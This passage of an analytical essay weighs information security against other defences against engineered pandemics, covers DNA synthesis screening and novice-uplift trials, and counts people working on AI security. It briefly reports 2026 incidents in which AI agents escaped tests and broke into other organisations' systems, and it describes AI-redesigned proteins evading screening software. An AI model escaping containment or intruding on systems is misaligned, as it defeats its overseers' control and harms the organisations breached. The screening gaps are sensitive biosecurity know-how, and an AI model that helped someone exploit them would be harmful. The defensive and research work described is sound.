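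| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes a virus with pandemic potential worse than its natural form | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send in code to run on the data, which would never leave, and take out only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Much of the rest is ordinary information security, such as hardware keys, limits on bulk downloads, and decoy files that reveal an intruder. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes a similar system for the AI tools themselves, with stricter access for riskier tools.

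Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two biological AI models left out data on certain viruses, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But some of the researchers who proposed the data levels then further trained one of these models on the missing kind of data, and it improved, even on viruses it hadn't seen. Anyone with the model and the data could do the same. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, told Axios that legitimate scientists should have access but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it" (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026)).

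The proposal therefore covers only new data, and its benefits will depend on how much AI models can learn from data already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the riskiest abilities require laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence. They admit that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this works generally. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* says the controls could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm this.

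The controls would also need to work in every country with significant biological laboratories, because open data crosses borders. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to set clear rules for all scientists, including those who take no government money, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They accept that running the research environments will be expensive and want Congress to pay to build one that small laboratories can use.

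Even then, access controls may not stop states, the attackers who worry Zabel and Muehlhauser most, because states can run their own experiments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report from August 2026, which concluded that restricting information or materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states "might be immune to access controls".

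### Scientists usually publish it themselves

Sceptics can point out that the best-known leaks of dangerous biological knowledge weren't leaks at all. Lewis and colleagues discuss three famous cases:

1. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published the discovery that a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. Some experts feared that the same change could help a human virus escape a vaccine.
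2. In 2011, a Dutch virologist told a conference that his laboratory had made an animal virus contagious between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing this and a similar study. After a long dispute and a pause in such research, governments let most of the work resume.
3. In 2013, researchers reported an apparently new toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because nobody had an antidote.

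In all three cases, the scientists chose what to reveal, so better passwords would have made no difference. Lewis and colleagues think the best time to act is before the experiment, when a funder can still ask whether the results will be hazardous. They warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because attackers who follow a public argument about whether to publish learn which ideas experts fear most.

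Even expressing concern can spread a dangerous idea. Lewis and colleagues report that when other countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they were useful and started its own programme. Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because American officials were so worried about bioterrorism. Neither case involved a secret that a security team could have protected.

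These examples count against treating biological secrecy as mainly a problem for computer specialists. But thefts rarely become public, so we can't know from the record how many secrets spies have taken.

### What secrecy costs the defenders

The toxin case also shows the main drawback of secrecy. Because the researchers withheld the sequence, few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually got samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first researchers had thought, and disputed the claim that existing antidotes didn't work. The sequence was probably much less dangerous than it had seemed, and withholding it made this harder to discover.

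Delay could do far more harm at the start of a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how the data levels might have worked in early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech had chosen vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

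*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes lifting the restrictions during a serious outbreak and suggests that expert panels could decide when to do so. The blog post supports the general approach, but points out that a panel would have had to decide in January, before anyone knew how bad the outbreak would be and perhaps before the panel had met. One solution would be to reverse the default, so that data about any new human outbreak stayed open unless a panel voted to restrict it. That would make the decision faster, but it would release some of the most sensitive data before anyone had reviewed it.

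Secrecy can also stop outsiders from noticing dangerous work. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who told students from other laboratories about a planned experiment in 1972. A scientist who heard about it warned the student's supervisor of a danger the laboratory hadn't fully considered. If the student had kept quiet, the scientist wouldn't have known to object.

The same habit makes it hard to set priorities. According to Crawford and colleagues, people in effective altruism often end discussions of biological risk by calling the subject an information hazard, even when the information is already public, and can't give their reasons because those might be hazardous too. A donor who wants to compare biological risk with AI risk needs some idea of how a catastrophe might happen. If specialists won't describe one, the donor has to trust them or look elsewhere. This also affects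 the case for biological security, because its advocates can't show outsiders the secrets they consider most worth protecting.

### Could a beginner use the information?

Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom teach the practical skills that laboratory work requires, and that a lack of these skills may be an important barrier to misuse. If so, keeping instructions secret adds less protection than it seems to, because some people who obtained them could not follow them. Crawford and colleagues expect this barrier to fall as laboratories become more automated. AI could also lower it by answering a beginner's questions at every step.

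*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to complete five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet.

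The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people perform worse. It also can't rule out a substantial benefit, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

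Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggested that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or might more than double it. Other results also suggested modest help. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

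A success rate of 5% is reassuring only if few people try. If 20 beginners each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attackers would have a harder job than the participants, though, because they would have to find a laboratory and buy materials without anyone noticing, and combine the steps that Hong and colleagues had separated.

### Newer models and trained users

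The trial is already partly out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill wasn't the only reason they failed. A 2026 model gave correct advice where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong materials and procedure. This makes the original result less reassuring, because bad advice is a barrier that AI companies are removing as they improve their products.

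With AI, beginners already do much better on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed people who had only the internet, and on some tasks even experts. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial noted that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, among other models, but hardly any of that ability turned into finished laboratory work.

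Trained scientists probably gain more than beginners, since they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues contrast their results with projects in which AI sped up the work of experienced researchers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute recently used specialised AI models to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the people who made them were experts with excellent laboratories.

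There is no equivalent of the Hong trial for experts. A comment on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests that about 100 randomly assigned experts would probably be enough for such a trial, despite their different levels of skill. AI companies publish their own tests of biological risk, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that differences in methods and baselines make the results hard to compare. It adds that these tests are less consistent in covering the programmes that give vetted users more access. Those users are the most likely to have the training to benefit.

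### How much of the risk can security reach?

Security prevents a biological attack only if the attacker needs unpublished information, would get it by theft, and fails to steal it because of better protection. We can multiply these together:

**Share of attacks that security prevents** = (share that need unpublished information) × (share of those in which the attacker would steal it) × (share of the thefts that security stops)

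Nobody has measured any of the three, so these numbers only show how far apart reasonable people could be:

| | A sceptic's guess | A supporter's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need unpublished information | 20% | 60% |
| Of those, attackers who would steal it | 25% | 60% |
| Thefts that security stops | 40% | 50% |
| **Attacks prevented** | **2%** | **18%** |

Better AI could raise or lower the estimate. If models supply the skill that beginners lack, a missing secret will be the only obstacle for more people, and the first share will rise. But a model that can advise on laboratory work may also be able to work out the secret, in which case the attacker would not need to steal it. AI also makes break-ins easier, which raises the second share and probably lowers the third.

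The sceptic's 2% would still be worth having if it took few resources, and some of it probably does. Fairly few researchers hold the most sensitive notes on weak points in our defences, and they could protect these notes by making fewer copies and getting occasional advice from a specialist. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought in 2019 that most of the security jobs they had in mind were in AI, so biology may need only a few security specialists. Controls on new data would take far more resources and need the agreement of many governments, and the case for them depends on experiments that BlueDot says nobody is doing.

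## How does information security compare with other defences against engineered pandemics?

Even if information security could prevent 18% of biological attacks, the more hopeful guess above, other defences would have to deal with the remaining 82%. Those defences act after an attacker has the knowledge, when the attacker still needs physical materials and the disease still has to spread through a population before it becomes a pandemic.

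| Defence | When it acts | Does it still help once the dangerous knowledge is public? |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Before the attacker knows what to do | No |
| Synthesis screening | When the attacker orders DNA | Yes, if the screener recognises the order |
| Early detection | After people start to catch the disease | Yes |
| Respirators and cleaner air | Before the pathogen enters someone's body | Yes |
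| Vaccines and treatments | Usually after scientists have identified the pathogen | Yes, if scientists can make one that works |

### Synthesis screening

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that synthesize it. Synthesis screening means checking these orders and the customers who place them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that companies like his compare each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

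Screening DNA orders works even if the pathogen's genome has been public for decades, and publication makes the genome easier to add to the screening database. But an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, cite an estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the order.

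The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, and report orders that raise concerns. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

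It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or companies, and a future administration could revise it. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

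Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are another gap. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that this screening has to be built into the machine and hard to tamper with. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, which funds such work, know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

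Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. But an attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could order from one of those. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through, so screening depends partly on secrecy.

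Joshua and colleagues admit that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped. New laboratory techniques mean that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless companies update them. Joshua and colleagues are optimistic about these updates but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being worthwhile.

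### Can AI get past the screening software?

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested one way AI could weaken screening. They redesigned dangerous proteins with open-source AI tools and found that the screening software DNA companies use often failed to recognise the results. They then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection, especially of the variants most likely to work like the originals. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the study covered more than 75,000 variants, and the patched software still missed a small fraction.

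This was a test of software, so a variant that escaped detection wouldn't necessarily have been dangerous. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the project's leader, Eric Horvitz, says only that the aim was to preserve the proteins' structure and "potentially" their function. The fix also applies to redesigned versions of known dangerous proteins. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre describes predicting entirely new dangerous proteins as a significant future challenge.

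Before publishing, Horvitz's team worked quietly with the people who could fix the software. *Science* first rejected the paper for being too vague to reproduce. The Tech (2025) reports that Horvitz then endowed a non-profit group to decide, person by person, how much detail to share, and that *Science* had never used such a system. Secrecy had to last only until the fix was ready, but it was useful because attackers could otherwise have used the details while every company was still unprotected.

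### The secrets inside a screening system

A screening system has two secrets of its own to protect. A customer's order might reveal an unreleased drug, and the list of dangerous sequences might help someone choose a weapon or avoid detection. Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, a free screening system, to protect both. In outline, it works like this:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short pieces and scrambles each one with a random number.
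2. It sends the scrambled pieces to several servers, each of which holds part of a secret key.
3. The servers use the key to turn each piece into a code, without learning what the piece was. The company's software then removes the effect of the random number.
4. A database stores the dangerous sequences only as codes made with the same key. It compares the two sets of codes and reports any matches.

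If the formula didn't use a secret key, someone could run every possible short piece through it and work out what the codes stood for. Because the key is split across servers, a hacker has to break into several of them, such as three out of five, before the system changes the key. The servers also limit how many pieces each company can check, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by guessing.

This protection is cheap. Baum and colleagues, who designed the system, estimated in 2024 that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years, though each company would also need its own computer. In their trial on 67 million letters of DNA from real customer orders, the system denied 0.41% of the genes, all of which came from pathogens closely related to the ones on its list.

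*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, showed that SecureDNA's servers didn't properly check who was connecting to them, which could have let an attacker get around the limit on queries. The designers have since fixed this. They told the reviewers that keeping the list of hazards secret isn't very important, because most known hazards are already public, and that secrecy matters mainly for the few that scientists have only just discovered. The reviewers still consider secrecy an important goal, partly because the list also contains altered versions of dangerous sequences, and an attacker would like to know which ones.

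### Early detection

The best-known plan for defending people after prevention fails comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in October 2025. Its four parts are protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and vaccines or treatments. The written version, *The four pillars*, estimates that the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Snyder-Beattie was trying to attract staff and donors, and I know of no independent check of his cost estimate.

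Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that ordinary tests can't explain. That can take too long if the disease causes no symptoms at first. HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it in the 1980s, and an airborne virus that behaved like HIV could infect most of the world in that time. Metagenomic sequencing avoids the problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, including anything nobody was looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, uses it on wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States and has also swabbed people in the Boston subway.

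Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the project would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1% of a population. He admitted this wasn't very good. His goal is 0.1%, for less than about $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, a pathogen takes about 17 days to get from 1% of the population to half, and about 27 days from 0.1%, so detecting it at 0.1% gains ten days. If infections double every 30 days, earlier detection gains 100 days.

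Ten days would make a big difference only if governments are ready to use them. The method also might miss a dangerous new bacterium that looked ordinary, because the project filters out most of the bacteria in each sample to make rare viruses easier to find.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Of the routes a pathogen can take into the body, the lungs are the hardest to protect. Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber or silicone masks that typically filter out at least 99% of incoming particles. A wearer can keep the same filters for six months, and the masks last 10 to 20 years in storage. Some also filter exhaled air. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear this type, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. He thinks this would stop even the most contagious diseases that spread between people.

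*The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators for American workers who would have to leave home to run power plants, hospitals and water systems. It puts the cost at less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Good respirators cost about $50 at the time, so 30 million would have cost $1.5 billion, and the budget depends on making them much cheaper. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10, which would work out to 50 cents a year if a respirator lasted 20 years.

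Protection also depends on people keeping their masks on. If someone wears a mask that blocks 99% of particles but takes it off for a tenth of the time they are exposed, their total exposure falls by a factor of only about nine. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be careful when infection means almost certain death. They might be less careful with a milder disease. He also acknowledges that healthcare workers dislike these masks because they look frightening and make it harder to talk.

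People also need somewhere safe to take their masks off. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and certain pathogen-killing vapours can clean indoor air. Snyder-Beattie cites experiments from the 1940s in which a vapour reduced the pathogens in the air by a factor of 10,000. He expects a factor of about 30 in a normal building, where fresh air keeps replacing the treated air, and wants more research on breathing the vapour for long periods. He thinks ultraviolet lamps would take more than two years to install widely. He would spend $5 million to $10 million a year testing whether ordinary people could protect a building in an emergency with materials they already have.

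Air filters that run every day protect people before anyone knows there is an outbreak, whereas people put on respirators only after a warning. Snyder-Beattie doesn't emphasise this advantage of cleaner air over masks.

### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and drugs are probably the only permanent way to end a severe pandemic, since people can't live in masks and sealed buildings forever. But most work against only one pathogen or a group of related ones. Governments can stockpile them against known pathogens or try to develop them quickly once a new one appears.

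Stockpiling is expensive. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for more than $1 billion, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker might spend a thousand to ten thousand times less. An attacker can also choose a pathogen the stockpile doesn't cover, or modify one it does. Soviet scientists, for example, made a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. Developing a vaccine after an attack avoids guessing which pathogen to prepare for, but it takes time that masks and detection would have to provide. Snyder-Beattie suspects that a treatment is possible in principle for any biological weapon, though he calls this an open question.

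Governments have spent far more on biodefence than his plan would cost, but they tend to prepare for a repeat of the last attack. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, annual US biodefence funding rose from roughly $700 million to nearly $8 billion in 2005. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile for a decade. Biodefence funding can also be insecure. In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed cutting funding for BARDA, the agency that develops medical defences, by about 36%, although Congress refused.

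### Secrecy fails for good

A government that buys too few respirators one year can buy more the next, but it can't undo a leak of information. Physical defences also work against natural outbreaks and pathogens that nobody predicted. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that there is about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year. Respirators and clean air would be valuable in such a pandemic even if it didn't start with an attack, whereas protecting secrets would do nothing to stop it.

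Good physical defences would also make secrecy less valuable. Suppose that biological attacks would otherwise do 100 units of harm, that security prevents 18% of them, and that physical defences reduce the harm from any attack by 80%:

| Defence | Harm prevented if it is the only one | Extra harm prevented if the other is already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 18 | 3.6 |
| Physical defences | 80 | 65.6 |

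Information security loses four-fifths of its value if physical defences are already in place, while physical defences lose less than a fifth of their value if security is already in place. These numbers are invented, but physical defences would keep a larger share of their value than security whenever they reduce harm by a larger percentage.

People who favour secrecy can reply that most of these defences don't exist yet. Until they do, security keeps its full value, and it imposes little burden where few people hold the information. A secret might have to last only until there are enough respirators. Snyder-Beattie would probably agree with much of this. He calls prevention "Plan A", and in 2025 most of his programme's money still went to it, though he was talking about screening and safeguards on AI models rather than protection against hackers. He describes his plan as a way to buy time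 for vaccines and treatments.

I find this reply convincing for cheap precautions, as long as someone uses the time to build the defences. It is much weaker for expensive controls, because the same money might buy a stockpile that would still be useful after a leak.

### Should people move from AI safety to biosecurity?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, suggested that some generalists (people who are good at running organisations, writing, research and getting things done) should switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She was a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's at the time. Cotra thinks AI is a much more important problem, with a 20% to 30% risk of existential catastrophe, compared with 1% to 3% from biology. But biology seems much more neglected to her, with plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk.

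On those figures, the risk from AI is about 7 to 30 times as large as the risk from biology. To reduce risk by the same amount, someone who switched from AI to biology would have to remove a share of the biological risk 7 to 30 times as large as the share of AI risk they would otherwise have removed. That is possible in a very small field, but Cotra presents it as a bet. She says biology isn't her area and that she partly relies on Snyder-Beattie for the size of the risk, so her figures don't independently confirm his. One reader objected that comparing the two risks ignores other effects of AI, such as concentrated power. Another saw little evidence that biology threatens human existence.

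Cotra's examples of useful work are detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. Her argument therefore gives a good manager a reason to consider making respirators. A security engineer has less reason to switch to this work, because Snyder-Beattie was mainly looking for people who could run organisations, make grants, manufacture masks or analyse genetic data.

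## How neglected is the work?

Almost every bank, hospital and government department pays people to keep hackers out, and a large industry sells them the tools. When people who worry about catastrophes call information security neglected, as many do, they mean a small part of it.

Most security specialists protect their employers from everyday threats such as ransomware, fraud and leaks of customer data. The leading AI companies also employ specialists to guard their model weights, because the weights are worth money to them. Work aimed at preventing catastrophes often has no paying customer. No bank would buy a tool that lets two governments check what is running in each other's data centres, and few companies would pay for protection against a major state's best spies. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI security* describes security as "a crowded market" but says very few firms work on AI control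 or on defending systems against states.

The field's boundaries aren't sharp, because the same work can address several threats. For example, an engineer who blocks outgoing traffic from an AI company's servers hinders blackmailers, spies and the company's own AI agents. The field looks much less neglected if you count such engineers.

### Chaver's count

The most detailed figures come from Chaver. She listed organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each organisation contributed to relevant projects. She excluded work that relies heavily on machine learning research, such as alignment training.

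| Problem | On her shortlist? | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | Yes | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models | Yes | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use models, and for what | Yes | 2–10 |
| Verifying what computers are doing | Yes | 20–30 |
| Getting work out of untrusted AI systems | Yes | 5–15 |
| Preventing and responding to rogue AI systems | Yes | 1–5 |
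| Recognising and reporting incidents | No | 5–10 |
| Measuring AI systems' hacking skills | No | 70–80 |
| Securing code that AI writes | No | 120–150 |
| Red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) | No | 200 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | No | 150–200 |
| Proving where images, text and other evidence came from | No | 150–200 |

Chaver's shortlist has five problems because she treats theft and tampering as one. She counts about 120 people working on them, consistent with the midpoints of the shortlist's six rows, which add up to 119. Many do so only part-time, and she thinks their combined work equals that of about 40 to 60 full-time people. The five largest fields she left off the shortlist have between 690 and 830 contributors.

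She thinks those larger fields are important but relatively well supplied with money, talent and attention. She can't have chosen by size alone, because she also left out incident reporting, which has five to ten contributors. She considers it a reasonable objection that other fields may be even smaller and matter at least as much.

The numbers are rough, and Chaver says she probably missed independent researchers and work that isn't public. They also depend heavily on who counts as a contributor. She estimates that 30 to 40 people work on preventing theft, but Thiergart and colleagues say the technical group of their SL5 Task Force has about 100 members, and the Institute for Security and Technology mentions "over 50 participants" in the same project. Some of those members may do very little, or may have joined after Chaver counted, but a broader definition could easily triple her figure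 for theft.

### How many people work on security at AI companies?

Public head counts for these teams are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from job advertisements. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed listings on the 80,000 Hours job board from the three years to March 2026. Of the 645 jobs at six AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek), 314 (49%) called for information security skills, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research.

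The 80,000 Hours job board probably contains an unusually large share of security jobs, because it lists jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, and security is one of its priority career paths. The listings therefore don't show that half of new staff at AI companies work on security. Zurek also warns that one advertisement can cover several vacancies and that a company may advertise the same vacancy twice. Still, 314 advertisements is a lot compared with 120 people in Chaver's whole field.

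Suppose the field has 50 full-time workers, and AI companies employ another 300 people whose work serves the same purpose. One recruit adds 2% to the 50 but only 0.3% to all 350. Using the 2% figure without lowering the estimate of tractability to match would make the recruit look about seven times as valuable as using the 0.3% figure would.

The overlap with work at AI companies varies by problem. Their staff have a direct interest in stopping thieves and controlling how customers use their models, but less reason to build equipment that would let a foreign government inspect their computers.

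### The 2019 forecast

In June 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on reducing catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They expected that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. They thought it at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 if projects to build very powerful AI grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

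Both of those conditions seem to have come true, and the field has grown faster than Zabel and Muehlhauser's central forecast. Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents is already well above 25, and the forecast period doesn't end until 2029. But the two figures measure different things. Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast how many experts employers would want across AI and biology, while Chaver estimated how many people were already working on AI alone, including some policy researchers who aren't security experts.

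A field can also grow several times over and still be neglected if the problem grows faster. The AI models someone might have stolen in 2019, for example, couldn't break into a company network. So the field's growth is good evidence that people have noticed the problem, but much weaker evidence that the field has nearly enough staff to deal with it.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but as Brundage and Ladish both argue, those reasons run out before the public's do.

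Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points is then worth $20 million to the developer and $200 million in total. If it costs $10 million, the developer should buy it, and a donor who paid for it would mostly be saving the developer money. If it costs $50 million, the developer would lose $30 million by buying it, though the world would gain $150 million. Outside money or government rules would therefore do the most good on measures that cost less than their total benefit but more than they are worth to the developer.

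There is some evidence that companies stop short in this way. In 2024, RAND judged that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need far more investment than companies appeared to be on course to make. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief from Coefficient Giving, says that companies' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. It adds that most of the leading Chinese models Coefficient Giving knows of are open-weight, so their developers have no secret weights to protect.

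Companies can also fail to protect things even when they have strong reasons to. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents about chip design, even though most people regard Google as a leader in security. A stronger commercial incentive might not have prevented this.

### What changed in 2026

Chaver found only one to five people working on rogue AI systems, the smallest number in her table. At least this part of her count is now out of date because of the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Her review doesn't mention the incidents and probably came before them. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have both had staff working on how to contain and monitor their own agents.

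Some of the new work also protects against thieves. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic has reduced the number of systems and staff with standing access to weights and customer data, and now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

The extra staff may not stay. Anthropic's earlier transfer of about 150 product engineers was temporary, according to eSecurity Planet. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security first among four areas where the company needs to improve "quickly and dramatically", which suggests a longer commitment.

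Politicians are paying attention too. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The letter gives the company another reason to hire, though it doesn't itself add anyone to the field.

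Finding flaws in widely used software has attracted even more effort. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox browser's team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the entire previous year. Chaver already considered this sort of work relatively well resourced before then.

New attention tends to go to whatever has just failed. The July incidents involved agents that escaped from tests, so companies have good reason to improve their tests. The incidents didn't involve secret loyalties or a government cheating on an agreement, so those problems have probably attracted far fewer new people than containing agents has.

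### Is the shortage one of money or people?

Money seems to be less scarce than people who can find projects to fund. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers are available to find projects for them.

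Neither figure is for security alone. The $2 billion also covers causes such as global health and animal welfare, and the tens of billions are hoped for but not yet granted. The second source is also meant to recruit grantmakers, which is an incentive to stress how badly funders need them. But if its description is even roughly right, a typical donor can't assume that a good security project is available for more funding.

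Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* tries to create such projects. Its first group will work on AI security, mainly on the problems in Chaver's shortlist. Participants get six months to two years to research a problem and plan an organisation or team to tackle it. The funder aims to match their current salaries up to a cap. It looks for problems that other funders and "the market" neglect, and hopes for plans that could grow to $10 million or more, but it doesn't promise to fund them.

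Chaver thinks the biggest gap is between research and finished products. Policy researchers at places like RAND propose protections for AI, but outside the AI companies there are few engineers to build and test them. The field most needs experienced security engineers, people who understand AI hardware and large computer systems, people who can write standards, and founders. A new policy researcher could still be useful, but might add to the proposals that nobody has time to build.

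A few people who take up a proposal could have an effect out of proportion to their number. Chaver gives the example of a method for checking the location of advanced chips. The think tank IAPS was the first to promote it publicly, the Trump administration's AI action plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. This is one success, chosen by someone who wants more people to do such work, and Nvidia may have had its own reasons for doing so.

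### What does one more recruit add?

Zabel and Muehlhauser gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy had failed to fill its security job after more than a year:

- The best candidates could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures, often managing large teams at well-known companies.
- The job was a mixture of research, advice to grantees and building up the field, which didn't match a familiar job title or help much with a later career in the industry.
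- Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to attract and judge candidates easily.
- Whoever got the job would learn sensitive information and the weaknesses of other organisations' systems.
- Grantees might feel obliged to work with a person their funder had hired, even if they had doubts.

Only the first of these is clearly about a shortage of experts. The others had more to do with the job and the employer, and an AI company looking for a security engineer wouldn't face most of them. Some of these obstacles have shrunk. The incubator lets participants choose their own problem and may match their current pay, and 80,000 Hours says that even non-profits can now offer salaries comparable to other security jobs.

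How hard a job is to fill affects how much a recruit adds by taking it. Here is a comparison with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of good done per year:

| | AI company | Small non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Good the recruit does in the job | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that someone else would have taken it | 90% | 30% |
| Good that other person would have done | 90 | 40 |
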